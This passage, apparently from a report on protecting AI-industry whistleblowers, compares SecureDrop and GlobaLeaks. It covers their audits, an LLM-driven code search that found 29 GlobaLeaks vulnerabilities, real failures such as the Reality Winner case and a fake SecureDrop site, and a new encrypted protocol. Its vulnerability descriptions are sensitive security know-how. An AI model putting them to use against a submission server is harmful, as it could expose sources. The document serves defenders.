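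Neither the journalist nor the source would notice anything. The attacker could also pose as the source and write to the journalist, who would probably trust the message because the conversation was already under way. In the earlier example, someone working for the AI developer could learn which points the journalist was still trying to confirm, then supply false answers.

Femmer and Sesterhenn think taking over sd-proxy would be very difficult, and scored the medium flaw 4.5. The attacker would not get the private Submission Key, and the Foundation says the flaws do not let anyone recover submissions. It has not yet fixed either flaw, but plans to add another layer of encryption between the server and the Inbox, which requires changes to both.

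Another low-severity flaw could have let a malicious file tamper with others if a journalist printed files from several sources in one session. The developers now print in a separate virtual machine that restarts after each use, and they also plan to clean documents before printing. X41 first listed this flaw as a note and raised it to a vulnerability at the Foundation's request, which is some evidence that the client wasn't trying to make the results look good. The remaining low-severity flaw turned out to be harmless, and the auditors downgraded it.

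The Foundation attributes four of the notes to SecureDrop's basic architecture. They concern encryption on the server, the shared private key, the shared inbox and the automatic unpacking of files after decryption. No small patch can change these, and the Foundation intends to address them in a replacement protocol. A researcher deciding whether to use SecureDrop today should probably give the shared key and the server's access to unencrypted uploads more weight than any of the four numbered flaws, though neither has a severity rating.

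### The GnuPG flaws of December 2025

The Workstation decrypts submissions with GnuPG, a widely used encryption program. *Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG* (Obenour, 2025), posted to a security mailing list on 27 December 2025, describes new flaws, one of which could let an attacker run their own code. SecureDrop's server was less exposed because its developers had switched it to another encryption program, Sequoia, before the 2024 audit.

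Femmer and Sesterhenn found one way the flaws could affect the Inbox. GnuPG sometimes prints a warning about malformed data but still reports success, and the Inbox checked the warnings only when GnuPG reported failure, so it might have accepted a tampered message. The auditors recorded this as a note without direct security impact, and the developers fixed it by making the Inbox check the warnings every time.

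Neither the auditors nor the Foundation reports a working attack on SecureDrop using these flaws. An attacker who ran code through GnuPG would have gained access to the virtual machine that holds the private Submission Key. That machine has no network connection, so the attacker would have needed another flaw to get the key out. Debian's *gpg.fail.md* shows that the Debian Linux project patched at least two of the flaws in its own packages. GnuPG's developers had left one of those two unfixed in older versions of the program.

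### Reading GlobaLeaks with AI models

In *What Can an Attacker Find With an LLM?*, Ongaro and Fiorillo (2026) asked how much someone with ordinary commercial access to large language models (LLMs) could find in GlobaLeaks. From 1 June to 1 July 2026, they examined version 5.0.94 (released on 31 May) for ISGroup.

The models first examined one component at a time, but this found mostly local mistakes. The next search therefore used a published catalogue of software weaknesses with 40 categories, such as errors in authentication or logging. For each category, a model searched the entire codebase, which took between 2 hours 20 minutes and nearly 7 hours. Running all 40 searches one after another would take roughly 4 to 12 days, but an attacker could run them in parallel.

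The models made about 12,000 requests and processed 1.24 billion tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure use.

| Model | Tokens | Cost | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 90 million | about $2,000 | $22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,080 million | $904 | $0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 million | $184 | $3.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 million | $51 | $5.10 |

People then checked the models' suggestions against the code and in some cases reproduced the attack. After they had thrown out duplicates and unsupported claims, 110 records remained:

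- 29 confirmed vulnerabilities
- 12 ways to overload the service
- 42 hardening recommendations
- 27 candidates that the reviewers decided were not flaws

Of the 29 vulnerabilities, two are high severity, twelve medium, fourteen low and one unrated. The unrated one apparently affects only old reports that GlobaLeaks stored before it encrypted them.

In its own announcement, GlobaLeaks (2026) describes the vast majority of findings as low-severity or informational. That is fair if hardening recommendations are included, as 64 of the 83 findings then fit that description. Of the 29 confirmed vulnerabilities, however, 14 are medium or high severity.

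After ISGroup sorted the candidate findings, the sponsor's developers took part in a second round of sorting. Ongaro and Fiorillo say they kept the final decision on what to include and how to rate it. They left all 27 rejected candidates in the report, including one titled "Recipient sees identity without approval", so an outside specialist can check whether the sponsor persuaded them to drop any.

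Finding 29 flaws in software audited so often is less damning than it sounds, because nobody had published an audit of the application itself since 2022. The 2024 test covered only the network. The developers made 2,652 changes to the code between the 2022 audit and the review, 183 of them in May 2026. Ongaro and Fiorillo do not say how many of the flaws existed in 2022.

### What five of the flaws could do to a source

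Suppose the researcher from the earlier example has reported a failed safety test to a regulator running version 5.0.94, where officials Anna and Ben can read the report. None of these five flaws would reveal the researcher's IP address, but several could show the report or the researcher's name to the wrong person.

Finding F-009, rated high severity, was that the server never checked the current password Anna had to enter when setting a new one. Anyone who sat down at her unlocked laptop while she was logged in could change her password and lock her out. The server would also re-encrypt her private key to match the new password, so the intruder could keep reading every report she had access to. They could also ask the researcher questions in her name until an administrator stepped in.

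**F-010 (high severity)** allowed users with disabled accounts to regain access. The login page blocked them, but the password-reset page did not. If Ben left the regulator for a job at the AI developer and an administrator disabled his account, he could still request a reset and get a normal session, as long as he received email at his registered address. He would also need his recovery key or two-factor code if the site asked for them, but a former official may well still have both. The danger is greatest at a regulator whose staff often move to the companies it supervises.

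**F-001 (medium)** let recipients export attachments that had been hidden from them. If the researcher attached a memo naming the five people who received it, Anna could mask the whole file so that ordinary recipients could not open it. The server would not let Ben download the masked file by itself, but it included the file if he exported the full report as a ZIP archive. The server also kept no record of exports, which Ongaro and Fiorillo list separately as a hardening problem, so Anna would have had no log entry showing that Ben had the memo.

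F-065, rated medium, let one official pass for another. Recipients can choose their own display names, and the site showed only those names when an official gave a colleague access to a report. A dishonest official could copy a colleague's name, or replace a letter with a Cyrillic one that looks the same, and wait to be selected by mistake. A related flaw, F-103, affected requests to the custodian for a source's name. The custodian also saw only the display name, so the same trick could reveal a researcher's identity to someone secretly helping the AI developer.

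Finding **F-102**, rated medium, allowed someone without an account to lock out every existing source. In the code that ISGroup reviewed, the browser generates the 16-digit receipt that a source uses to log in, and normally sends the server only a key derived from it. GlobaLeaks' documentation says instead that the server generates the receipt. The server still supported an older format, and used it for the whole site if any stored report was in that format. An attacker could submit one such report by altering the data their browser sent. The server would then check everyone's receipts the old way, and existing sources could no longer log in.

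Officials could still read the reports, and an administrator could restore access by repairing or removing the attacker's entry. Ongaro and Fiorillo rated the flaw medium because they give availability less weight than confidentiality, arguing that a source can come back when the site works again. But a frightened source might take a rejected receipt as a sign that the regulator had dropped the case, or send an ordinary email to ask what had happened.

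F-011, a vulnerability rated low, could also have been serious on shared servers where organisations can sign up by themselves. An attacker could in some cases register a web address that another organisation was already using, and new sources who visited that address would then have written to the attacker. The rating is low because few servers are set up this way and administrators get a notice of each sign-up.

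### Whether the flaws are fixed

GlobaLeaks says its developers have addressed all the issues and fixed all confirmed vulnerabilities "starting with version 5.0.96", released on 24 June. But in ISGroup's report, published on 30 July, Ongaro and Fiorillo write that the project had addressed "the most critical items" and should close the remaining issues through its normal releases. They did not verify any fixes, because this was outside their engagement.

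The two accounts can be reconciled. The auditors may have had no reason to follow every later change, and "starting with" could mean that the fixes began in 5.0.96 and continued in later versions. But the auditors kept collecting findings for a week after 24 June, so 5.0.96 may not contain every fix, and organisations should install the newest version.

The evidence for these fixes is therefore weaker than for SecureDrop, where both 7ASecurity and X41 checked the developers' repairs. A competent administrator could partly make up for this by trying the main attacks on a test copy of the current version, since ISGroup's 400-page report gives step-by-step instructions for them. Those instructions also make an instance still running 5.0.94 much easier to attack than it was before the report was published.

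### What cheap code reading changes

Using the models cost about $77 for each of the 41 vulnerabilities and overload problems. 7ASecurity's 52 working days of human auditing would cost $78,000 at an assumed $1,500 a day. This comparison makes the models look cheaper than they were, because it leaves out the time ISGroup's staff spent checking their suggestions, which ISGroup doesn't report. ISGroup also ran no parallel audit without AI, and the models' training data may have included earlier reports on GlobaLeaks.

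An attacker has less to check than an auditor, who must judge every candidate vulnerability. The attacker can try the likeliest ones on a private copy of the software and stop at the first that works. Cheaper models may also be enough for an attacker. GPT-5.5 found F-009, F-001 and F-065, at a total cost of $904 for all its work. The more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro found F-010 and F-102.

AI developers don't pay list prices for their own models, and may have better ones than the public can use. Attacking a regulator's server is a serious crime, and most companies would surely not risk it. But designers of submission systems can no longer assume that only states and specialist firms can afford to search their code for new flaws.

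Defenders can buy the same search. Suppose a version contains 20 serious flaws, and that the developers and an attacker each have a 50% chance of finding any given one. For each flaw, there is then a 25% chance that the attacker finds it and the developers miss it. The chance that the attacker ends up with at least one such flaw is

1 − 0.75²⁰ ≈ 99.7%.

If the developers' chance of finding each flaw rises to 90%, the result is

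1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

That is still uncomfortable, but the calculation assumes the two searches are independent. If both sides run similar models over the same code, they will tend to find the same flaws. This helps the developers if they search first and operators install the fixes promptly. Ongaro and Fiorillo recommend a full review of this kind at least once a year, and after any change to logins, sessions, encryption or the separation between tenants.

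The longer list of flaws in GlobaLeaks does not show that it is less safe than SecureDrop. GlobaLeaks has more features, and ISGroup examined all of its code with a method that neither 7ASecurity nor X41 describes using. A similar search of SecureDrop might also find many flaws.

### What an audit cannot show about one instance

An audit covers one version of the software on one date. 7ASecurity tested a release candidate of SecureDrop 2.9.0, but newsrooms were running 2.16 by autumn 2026.

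A GlobaLeaks site's security depends on its settings as much as its version. An auditor cannot tell from the code whether a given regulator has turned on key escrow or requires Tor or two-factor logins. Ongaro and Fiorillo warn that the default settings do not always give the strongest confidentiality. One of their hardening notes concerns a way around the Tor-only setting, so operators who use it should still test it from an ordinary browser.

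The people who run an instance are also mostly outside the scope. ISGroup did not count it as a vulnerability if an administrator misused powers that the software deliberately grants. Its auditors also could not know whether a regulator's hosting company keeps connection logs, or whether someone who receives reports forwards them to a personal email account.

An organisation can close part of this gap by hiring someone to test its installation and publishing the test date, the software version and a summary of the results. Security certificates, such as those held by the vendor of the EU's tool, usually cover a company's procedures and don't list flaws that a source could look up. An AI researcher choosing between two recipients could reasonably prefer the one that publishes its test results and says when it last updated the software, but would still have to take its word for both.

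## How submission systems have failed in operation

Most documented failures happened before a submission reached the server or after a recipient opened it, whereas auditors look for flaws in code. The case with the worst outcome for the source involved no submission software.

### Traces on the source's side

Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, mailed a printed classified report to The Intercept in May 2017. The agency found that six people had printed the report, but only Winner's work computer showed email contact with The Intercept. The emails were about a podcast, but they were enough to single her out. A court later sentenced her to five years and three months in prison. Lam, Gulcelik and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Local Sources*, cite her case and Edward Snowden's as ones that drew attention to the risks sources run.

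A reporter's phone records can expose a source in much the same way. The Intercept (2025) reports that US investigators asked phone companies for records of the work and personal numbers of journalists at CNN, The New York Times and The Washington Post. Such records show who contacted a reporter and when, though not what was said.

Sources can leave traces that seem harmless at the time. SecureDrop's *Landing Page* warns that repeatedly checking a newspaper's website for the story can flag someone as its source. SecureDrop's developers also advise sources not to discuss leaking, even with people they trust.

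### Preparing a leak with a chatbot

On 24 September 2026, SecureDrop's developers added AI chatbots to their advice. In *Warning sources against using AI chatbots*, they ask newsrooms to tell sources not to use any service linked to their identity, such as a chatbot or search engine they are logged in to, while preparing to make contact. The warning covers both research, such as asking how to reach a reporter, and help with the material itself. The developers recommend using Tor Browser for everything connected with the disclosure, if possible.

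A chatbot history can reveal more than a list of searches because people explain their situation to the chatbot. *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots* (Halgand-Mishra, 2026) reports that several people came to The Signals Network, a whistleblower support group, because ChatGPT had recommended it. Halgand-Mishra, who runs the group, worries about how much they had typed to get that recommendation.

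US courts have let litigants obtain their opponents' chatbot conversations. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that legal privilege did not cover what a fraud defendant had typed into a chatbot before his indictment, so prosecutors could use it, according to Goodwin's *AI Chatbots, Privilege, and Pitfalls* (2026). TechSpot reports that a Washington Post review found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. In one, lawyers defending social media companies obtained the ChatGPT history of a teenager suing the companies. An employee who sues an AI developer for retaliation could face the same demand.

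Chats can also leak by accident. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta fixes bug that leaked AI chats* describes a flaw that let a logged-in user of Meta's chatbot read other people's prompts by changing an ID number. Neither SecureDrop's developers nor Halgand-Mishra cites a source who was caught through a chatbot, so the warning is a precaution.

Staff at AI developers have more reason than most to keep disclosure material out of chatbots, because their employer may run the chatbot. The developer would then already hold the chat history, which another company would have to ask a court for. If a newspaper quoted an internal report, the developer could search its logs for the quoted sentence and find anyone who had pasted it into a chat.

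OpenAI already searches other records in a similar way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which cites The Information. Its security team reportedly feeds news articles about the company into a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. The system identifies files or channels containing the published information and who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

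Using a personal account doesn't solve the problem. The developer may promise not to look up customers' conversations, but an employee cannot check whether it keeps that promise. With a competitor's chatbot, the employer would normally need a court order to get the history. An open-weight model running on the source's own computer would leave no record with any company, though it might leave files on the disk.

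### Landing pages that expose visitors

Even a careful source has to find the newsroom's onion address, usually on its landing page. According to SecureDrop, some newsrooms, which it does not name, drew heavy criticism when they launched the system because their landing pages contained trackers. A tracker makes the visitor's browser contact an advertising or analytics company, which can record the visitor's IP address and the page they opened. Investigators can then demand these records from the company, which has much less reason than a newspaper to resist. SecureDrop does not report that any source was harmed.

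An employer watching the network can also see the word "securedrop" if a newsroom puts it in front of the domain name in the page's address, as in securedrop.example.com. If the word comes after the domain name, as in example.com/securedrop, HTTPS hides it and the visit looks like any other visit to the newspaper. A clickable onion link is risky too, because an ordinary browser may send the onion address to a DNS server.

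SecureDrop's developers now require newsrooms to avoid these mistakes to be listed in the project's public directory, with rare exceptions for the page's address. They also recommend that newsrooms keep no log of visits to the page. Newsrooms outside the directory don't have to follow any of this guidance.

Without HTTPS, anyone on the same network can see which page a visitor is reading and could replace the onion address with a false one. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Five years of Secure the News* reports the results of repeated scans of news sites. Half the sites had added an instruction telling browsers to connect only over HTTPS, and the share with an onion service for readers rose from 3% to 4%.

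Many newsrooms offer no secure channel. Lam and colleagues found that 191 of the 391 US news sites they checked had a page inviting tips.

| | Large outlets | Online-only outlets | Local outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites checked | 50 | 38 | 303 |
| Sites with a tip page | 43 | 23 | 125 |
| Tip pages offering SecureDrop | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Tip pages offering Signal | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Tip pages with a web form | 18 | 11 | 74 |
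| Tip pages offering email | 31 | 20 | 54 |

At least two of the large outlets put their forms on subdomains, and a subdomain's name can reveal that someone visited the form. Lam and colleagues consider an HTTPS form on the newspaper's main domain promising for local papers because it leaves little metadata at first contact. The newspaper's host can still see the visitor's IP address.

Freedom of the Press Foundation's undated survey, *How do newsrooms get their news tips*, found that about a third of more than 80 outlets offered SecureDrop and about a third offered Signal. The higher figures aren't surprising, because the survey covered leading newspapers and a selection of outlets that do investigative work.

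Newsrooms that offer secure channels don't always explain them well. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues describe one that told sources on its page that WhatsApp keeps metadata, but didn't explain what metadata is or how the FBI could use it to find them. The researchers also thought a novice would struggle to install Tor Browser, find the onion site and store the passphrase safely.

### Impostor sites

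A source can also end up on a convincing copy of a submission site. In September 2019, IT Security Guru (2019) reported on a page that imitated The Guardian's SecureDrop site and collected the codenames of sources who tried to log in. Whoever ran the page could use a stolen codename to log in to the real site as that source.

An impostor who steals a source's SecureDrop codename could learn a lot from the journalist's replies, and more by asking the journalist questions. SonicWall's *An Android spyware that spreads via a clever Phishing Campaign* overstates the danger when it warns that a stolen codename would reveal information the source had shared in the past, because SecureDrop does not show sources their earlier submissions.

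The page also offered an Android app that supposedly hid the user's location but was actually spyware. SonicWall's analysts counted 39 commands that its operator could send to an infected phone. According to Cyware's *Cybercriminals Target The Guardian With a Fake SecureDrop Site*, these commands could record calls, read text messages and track the phone's location. The app was more dangerous to a source than the fake login because it could reveal who they were.

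The researcher who found the page alerted The Guardian, and the page went offline. Cyware could not say whether the newspaper or the attackers had taken it down. No named victim appears in these accounts, but someone who had typed in a codename might never have noticed the theft.

Onion addresses are easy to imitate because people can't easily tell one long string of characters from another. The Intercept added an HTTPS certificate to its onion site, which gave sources another way to check that the site was genuine (The Intercept, *SecureDrop Tor hidden service now uses HTTPS*, 2015). SecureDrop's developers now also give each newsroom in their directory a short onion name that begins with the newsroom's own name. The developers tell sources not to use phones, so any SecureDrop page that offers a phone app is suspect.

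### The 2017 flaw and the reinstallations

The best-documented server failure came to light in October 2017, when Freedom of the Press Foundation's engineers found a three-year-old flaw in SecureDrop's installer, which downloads supporting software from volunteer-run servers. The installer should check each package's digital signature and stop if the check fails, but it skipped the check for three packages. Cybersecurity Help's *Man-in-the-middle attack in SecureDrop* (2017) identifies them as Tor, the clock-setting program ntp, and the keyring used to verify Tor's packages.

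An attacker who controlled the network between the newsroom and the download server could have replaced one of these packages with malicious code, which would have run on the newsroom's server from its first day. Like any intruder on a running server, the attacker could have read new submissions but could not have learned sources' IP addresses.

Such an attack would have been very hard to carry out. The downloads took seconds, so the attacker had to know about the flaw, know when and where the installation was happening, and already be able to alter the traffic. Learning the time of the installation would have required close surveillance of the newsroom or the Foundation. The developers thought only a state was likely to manage the attack, according to CyberScoop's *High-severity vulnerability found in SecureDrop system*.

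The Intercept reinstalled its submission system anyway. A corrected installer protects new servers but cannot clean one that an attacker took over years earlier, and checks run on that server may be unreliable. The Intercept shut down its old servers, obtained new hardware and generated new keys, which also changed its onion address. It restored existing sources' accounts but advised those sources to make contact and then open new ones.

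The New York Times also reinstalled, as part of a general update, while other organisations thought the risk too remote. The Foundation recommended reinstalling only to organisations facing a state adversary. These were reasonable responses to the same evidence, because reinstalling takes a newsroom far more work than patching and disrupts contact with its sources.

Jen Helsby, SecureDrop's lead developer at the time, told The Intercept that the team had seen no evidence that anyone else knew of the bug. A skilled intruder might still have used it without leaving evidence. The reports don't mention any source who came to harm.

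Installation also caused a smaller fault in 2026. SecureDrop's *Upgrade from 2.16.0 to 2.16.1* explains that some servers may have copied onion-service login credentials to the Monitor Server, where they didn't belong. The fault affected only newsrooms that had switched off alerts to journalists and had run the installation command since December 2025.

### Outdated and abandoned instances

A newsroom can also lose its instance by failing to keep up with changes in the software it runs on. In 2021, Ubuntu 16.04, the operating system on SecureDrop's servers, was going out of support while the Tor Project was retiring its older, 16-character onion addresses. The older addresses relied on technology open to several kinds of attack, according to the Tor Project's *V2 Onion Services deprecation* (2021). They were to stop working completely in Tor Browser that October.

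SecureDrop gave newsrooms until 30 April 2021 to move to a newer version of Ubuntu and longer onion addresses, and disabled the source site on instances that missed the deadline. The move required a full reinstallation, and there was no official way to do it remotely, so administrators had to go to the machines in person during pandemic travel restrictions.

SecureDrop's developers helped more than 40 instances move to a new version of Ubuntu, according to *Sprint Planning Meeting 2021 05 05* (2021). They noted that the support portal failed to deliver email for nearly a week, that some newsrooms installed the new system on hardware that was out of support, and that some people were "very fed up" with the clumsier parts of SecureDrop. The developers thought that supporting the new Ubuntu at least three months earlier would have helped. The notes do not include the number of instances that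 never moved.

A source who returned to a retired address would have found nothing there, and might have concluded that the newsroom had dropped the story. A change of address also helps impostors, because it makes a false notice of a new address more believable. Anyone who had saved the address The Intercept announced after its 2017 reinstallation would have needed a new one by late 2021.

An abandoned instance that still accepts submissions is more dangerous than one that has gone offline. After the 2025 change of operating system, SecureDrop's developers reported that they had upgraded all known, actively maintained instances. SecureDrop's *Upgrade from 2.12.8 to 2.12.9* warns that servers that were not upgraded no longer get Ubuntu's security updates. A source cannot easily tell this from the submission page. A listing in the public directory therefore suggests, but does not prove, that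 somebody maintains the server.

### Recipients' mistakes and seized devices

Even on a well-maintained server, a submission may sit unread for days. In most newsrooms that use SecureDrop, four or fewer reporters check it at least once a week, according to interviews in the Tow Center's *Newsroom Practices*. The most common rate was three times a week. At that rate, a message waits about 28 hours on average if the checks are evenly spaced, compared with three and a half days with weekly checks. The interviews are about a decade old, but the delay still matters to a researcher who reports a failed safety test two days before a model's release.

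Spam makes submissions slower to review. SecureDrop's developers warn that being listed in their directory may attract more of it. They offer to delist a newsroom that gets too much, but this also makes the newsroom harder for real sources to find. On a GlobaLeaks site with default settings, a report that nobody opens expires after 90 days.

Nobody publishes figures on how many submissions go unread. *Three years of SecureDrop* (Mehta, 2025) notes that the developers advise journalists not to reveal that a leak came through SecureDrop. The main evidence of the system's usefulness is therefore that newsrooms keep investing in it and tell the developers it helps. This secrecy also hides failures, so the absence of known victims is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a more public system.

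A recipient can also expose a source while checking that a document is genuine. Reporters at The Intercept showed the government a copy of the report that Winner had sent. Creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out of a secure building. Investigators then checked who had printed it and found six names.

After publication, outside researchers noticed faint yellow dots on the scanned pages. Many colour printers add these dots to encode the printer's serial number and the time of printing. The FBI's affidavit relied on the creases, the emails and the list of people who had printed the report, and did not mention the dots.

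SecureDrop would have hidden how the report reached The Intercept, but the same six people would still have been on the list. Reporters checking a leak from an AI developer can lower this risk by describing the findings in their own words instead of showing the company the file. Even then, an unusual number or distinctive phrase may point to a particular version.

The authorities can also seize a reporter's devices. In January 2026, FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, and took her phone, two laptops and a smartwatch. They were investigating a government contractor, already in custody, who was accused of keeping classified material. The seizure put other people at risk, since Natanson had recently written that more than a thousand government employees had contacted her over Signal.

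SecureDrop keeps submissions off a reporter's phone, but agents who take an unlocked Workstation could read whatever is on it. If the source and reporter have moved their conversation to Signal, the source also depends on the security of the reporter's phone.

### Repairs and running costs

SecureDrop's developers automated the 2025 operating system upgrade so that newsrooms would not have to repeat the work they did in 2021. *The point release that upgrades your entire OS* (Mehta, 2025) explains that each server generated a random number from one to five, which let the team upgrade about a fifth of the servers at a time. Administrators had slightly over a month to start the upgrade themselves.

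The automatic upgrades began on 22 April with 20% of the Application Servers and finished on 8 May, three weeks before support for the old system ended. The team found a bug after the first round, before most servers had upgraded automatically. Most of the 2025 upgrades needed no work from the newsroom, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *SecureDrop looking back at 2025* (2025).

Installation has also become easier. The Tow Center's *A Brief History of the SecureDrop Project* recounts that the outside specialists who first reviewed SecureDrop in 2013 gave up after thirty hours of trying to install it. The Foundation spent about ten months in all simplifying and automating the software before releasing the first working version that October. In early 2025, the SecureDrop team still had only seven or eight people.

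The software is free, and the Foundation sells priority support contracts. A newsroom must pay for staff time and for the hardware, which the developers estimate costs $2,200 to $2,400. The estimate below assumes staff time costs $60 an hour, installation and testing take a week, and three journalists each get a day of training.

| Task in the first year | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Installing and testing | 40 | $2,400 |
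| Training three journalists | 24 | $1,440 |
| Checking the inbox, half an hour three times a week | 78 | $4,680 |
| Maintenance, two hours a month | 24 | $1,440 |
| Total | 166 | $9,960 |

The first year costs about $12,300, including hardware, and each later year costs about $6,100. These figures exclude legal advice, paid support and the reporting itself, which will usually cost far more.

A national newspaper can easily afford to run SecureDrop. Local papers, which have lost about 43,000 jobs since 2005, find it harder, and none of the 303 local outlets that Lam and colleagues checked offered it. GlobaLeaks needs only one server, which several organisations can share, but each organisation still has to pay someone to read the reports.

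## End-to-end encrypted designs to replace the trusted server

SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks both process reports in readable form on the server, so a source has to trust whoever controls that machine. Myers thinks any responsibly designed communications system, including SecureDrop, should now use end-to-end encryption. He and his colleagues have had to design a new protocol for this because existing messengers rely on things an anonymous source does not have.

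### Why an ordinary messenger does not fit

Signal encrypts messages end to end, and many reporters use it. But a source needs a phone number to register, and the conversation stays on their phone. Signal's protocol also changes its keys with every message to limit how much a stolen key can decrypt, so both phones have to store the current keys. A SecureDrop source keeps only a passphrase, because Tor Browser erases everything else when it closes. One of Myers's predecessors built a SecureDrop prototype around Signal's protocol, but the source had nowhere to store the keys. Messaging Layer Security, a newer internet standard, has the same problem.

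The server could store the source's keys, encrypted with the passphrase. On a service with millions of users, nobody would notice one more encrypted file. A SecureDrop instance may have only one or two users a day, so a new file would suggest to anyone watching the server that the newspaper was getting a new leak.

Another option is trial decryption, in which every visitor downloads all the messages and tries to decrypt each one, so nobody needs an account. But anyone on the internet could count the messages, and an intelligence agency could copy them every day until it had a quantum computer able to decrypt them. Decryption might then expose a source who was still anonymous, even if the story was old.

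Academic systems that hide who is writing to whom also have trouble with first contact. In *Express* (2019), the sender and the recipient must first agree on a mailbox address, in person or through a separate protocol. If only journalists and their sources used the system, sending any message would also mark the sender as a source, so other people have to send cover messages. Hugenroth and colleagues get these messages from readers of The Guardian's app, but SecureDrop has no such audience.

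### Keys that come from a passphrase

Berra and colleagues, from the Freedom of the Press Foundation and ETH Zurich, published their replacement protocol in July 2026. The source's browser does the encryption, and the source stores nothing.

Suppose the researcher with the failed safety test visits a newspaper that has adopted the protocol. The browser shows a passphrase, *w*, and computes the researcher's private keys from it. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Struct Source*, part of the documentation for a prototype, gives the method:

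M = Argon2id(w)

private key = KDF(M, purpose)

Argon2id is the deliberately slow function that GlobaLeaks also uses, and M is a master key. KDF, a key derivation function, turns M into a different private key for each purpose. The researcher uses one key to authenticate messages, one to find replies, and one to learn which journalist sent a reply. The same passphrase produces the same keys on any computer, so the researcher can return from a different café on a different laptop. In 2015, Zhu had already suggested deriving a source's key from the passphrase.

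### Sending the report

The protocol relies on Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Everyone uses the same public number, g. Someone with a private number *a* can publish A = gᵃ, and nobody can feasibly compute *a* from A. If a second person has a private number *b* and publishes B = gᵇ, both can compute the same secret, because Bᵃ = Aᵇ = gᵃᵇ.

Before encrypting anything, the browser must check that the journalists' keys are genuine. Freedom of the Press Foundation signs the newsroom's key, the newsroom signs each journalist's key, and each journalist signs their own encryption keys. According to the Foundation's *Module api*, the source's software gets the Foundation's key separately, in advance. An intruder on the server therefore cannot simply substitute their own keys. But the source now depends on the Foundation, which could vouch for a false newsroom if someone stole its signing key or forced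 it to cooperate.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a, A = gᵃ | The researcher's private and public authentication keys |
| b, B = gᵇ | A key pair the journalist uses for one message |
| P | A one-time public key that should resist quantum computers |
| D | The journalist's public key for hiding the sender's key |
| r, R = gʳ | The journalist's key pair for finding messages |
| e, E = gᵉ | A key pair the browser creates for this message |
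| x, X = gˣ | A second such pair, used only for finding the message |

The browser then prepares an envelope:

1. It uses P to create a random secret, q, and a ciphertext from which only the journalist can recover q.
2. It computes h = KDF(Bᵉ ‖ Bᵃ, E ‖ B ‖ A), where ‖ means joining values end to end.
3. It combines the two secrets into a message key, k = KDF(h, q), and encrypts the report with k.
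4. It encrypts the researcher's public key, A, with D.
5. It computes Z = Rˣ, which will help the journalist find the envelope.
6. It sends the server E, the three ciphertexts, X and Z, and discards *e* and *x*.

The first three steps follow a construction from *Authenticated Modes for HPKE* (Berra, Myers and Shane, 2026), a proposed internet standard by three of the protocol's designers. HPKE is an existing standard for encrypting data with someone's public key. The draft doesn't mention SecureDrop, but the prototype contains the same components, so the protocol probably encrypts messages this way.

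The journalist's software uses the private key for D to recover A. It then computes Eᵇ (which equals Bᵉ) and Aᵇ (which equals Bᵃ), recovers q, and derives k. If k opens the message, the sender must have known either *a* or the journalist's own private key.

Each ingredient protects against a different loss. An attacker with a quantum computer could work out h but not q, while one who found a flaw in the newer quantum-resistant method would still need h. Someone who later finds the researcher's passphrase can compute Bᵃ but not Bᵉ, because the browser has discarded *e*, so earlier submissions stay secret. Once the journalist's software deletes *b*, someone who steals the laptop cannot decrypt intercepted copies of those submissions either.

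The journalist's replies have less protection because a source has no one-time keys. All of a source's keys come from the passphrase, so anyone who obtains it and copies of the encrypted replies can read those replies, even years later.

### Fetching without naming the recipient

The server now holds an envelope without a readable address. The journalist has to find it without revealing which envelopes are theirs. Each time someone asks for messages, the server picks a new random number, *y*, and computes two values for every envelope:

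Q = Xʸ

K = Zʸ

It encrypts the envelope's ID number with K and sends the visitor Q and the encrypted ID, which together form a clue. The journalist's software raises Q to the power of its own fetching key:

Qʳ = gˣʸʳ = Zʸ = K

It can therefore decrypt the ID and ask the server for that envelope. A visitor with any other fetching key gets the wrong number and cannot decrypt the ID. The researcher finds replies the same way, using the fetching key derived from the passphrase.

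Small numbers show that this works, though they offer no security. Let g be 5 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. If the journalist's *r* is 6, then R = 5⁶ = 8. If the browser picks *x* = 15, it sends X = 19 and Z = 2. The server picks *y* = 3, so Q = 5 and K = 8. The journalist raises Q to the power *r*, which is 5⁶, and also gets 8. Someone whose fetching key is 4 gets 5⁴ = 4, which doesn't match K and so can't decrypt anything.

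The server sends every visitor the same number of clues, filling empty places with random data (Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Function compute_fetch_challenges*). Myers uses 500 as an example, while the prototype returns 10. Because *y* changes with each request, a visitor who returns every hour cannot tell whether the list contains new messages.

A fixed list can fill up, however. If it has 500 places and an attacker adds 488 junk messages before the server refuses more, the attacker can infer that 12 places were already taken. The server could make this count less accurate by refusing messages at a random point below the limit, and a flood of junk would alert the newsroom anyway.

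The server's operator knows X, Z and the journalists' public keys, but cannot tell which journalist's key produced Z without knowing *x*. The operator can still see when an envelope arrives and when somebody downloads it, so Tor is needed to hide the downloader's identity. If the newspaper rents the server from a cloud company, that company can also see the time and size of each upload.

A future quantum computer could undo some of this protection, because the fetching step uses ordinary Diffie–Hellman. Someone who had copied the envelopes from the server could use it to recover *x* from X and then R from Z. This would reveal which journalist received each message and which replies went to the same source, but not the source's name or the text of the messages.

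### What the proofs and benchmarks cover

Berra and colleagues analyse the protocol in two ways. The first uses Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that none exist in a given model. The attacker in the model controls the network, can copy, alter and redirect every message, and may also have stolen certain keys. Tamarin assumes the encryption is perfect, so it can find mistakes in how the parties use their keys but not weaknesses in the encryption's mathematics.

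Game-based proofs address the mathematics. The attacker plays a precisely defined game, such as guessing which of two messages a ciphertext contains. The proof shows that winning noticeably more often than chance would mean solving a problem that mathematicians believe is hard. For the authenticated Diffie–Hellman part of HPKE, that is the Gap Diffie–Hellman problem, which is to compute gᵃᵇ from gᵃ and gᵇ with access to an oracle that confirms whether a guess is right.

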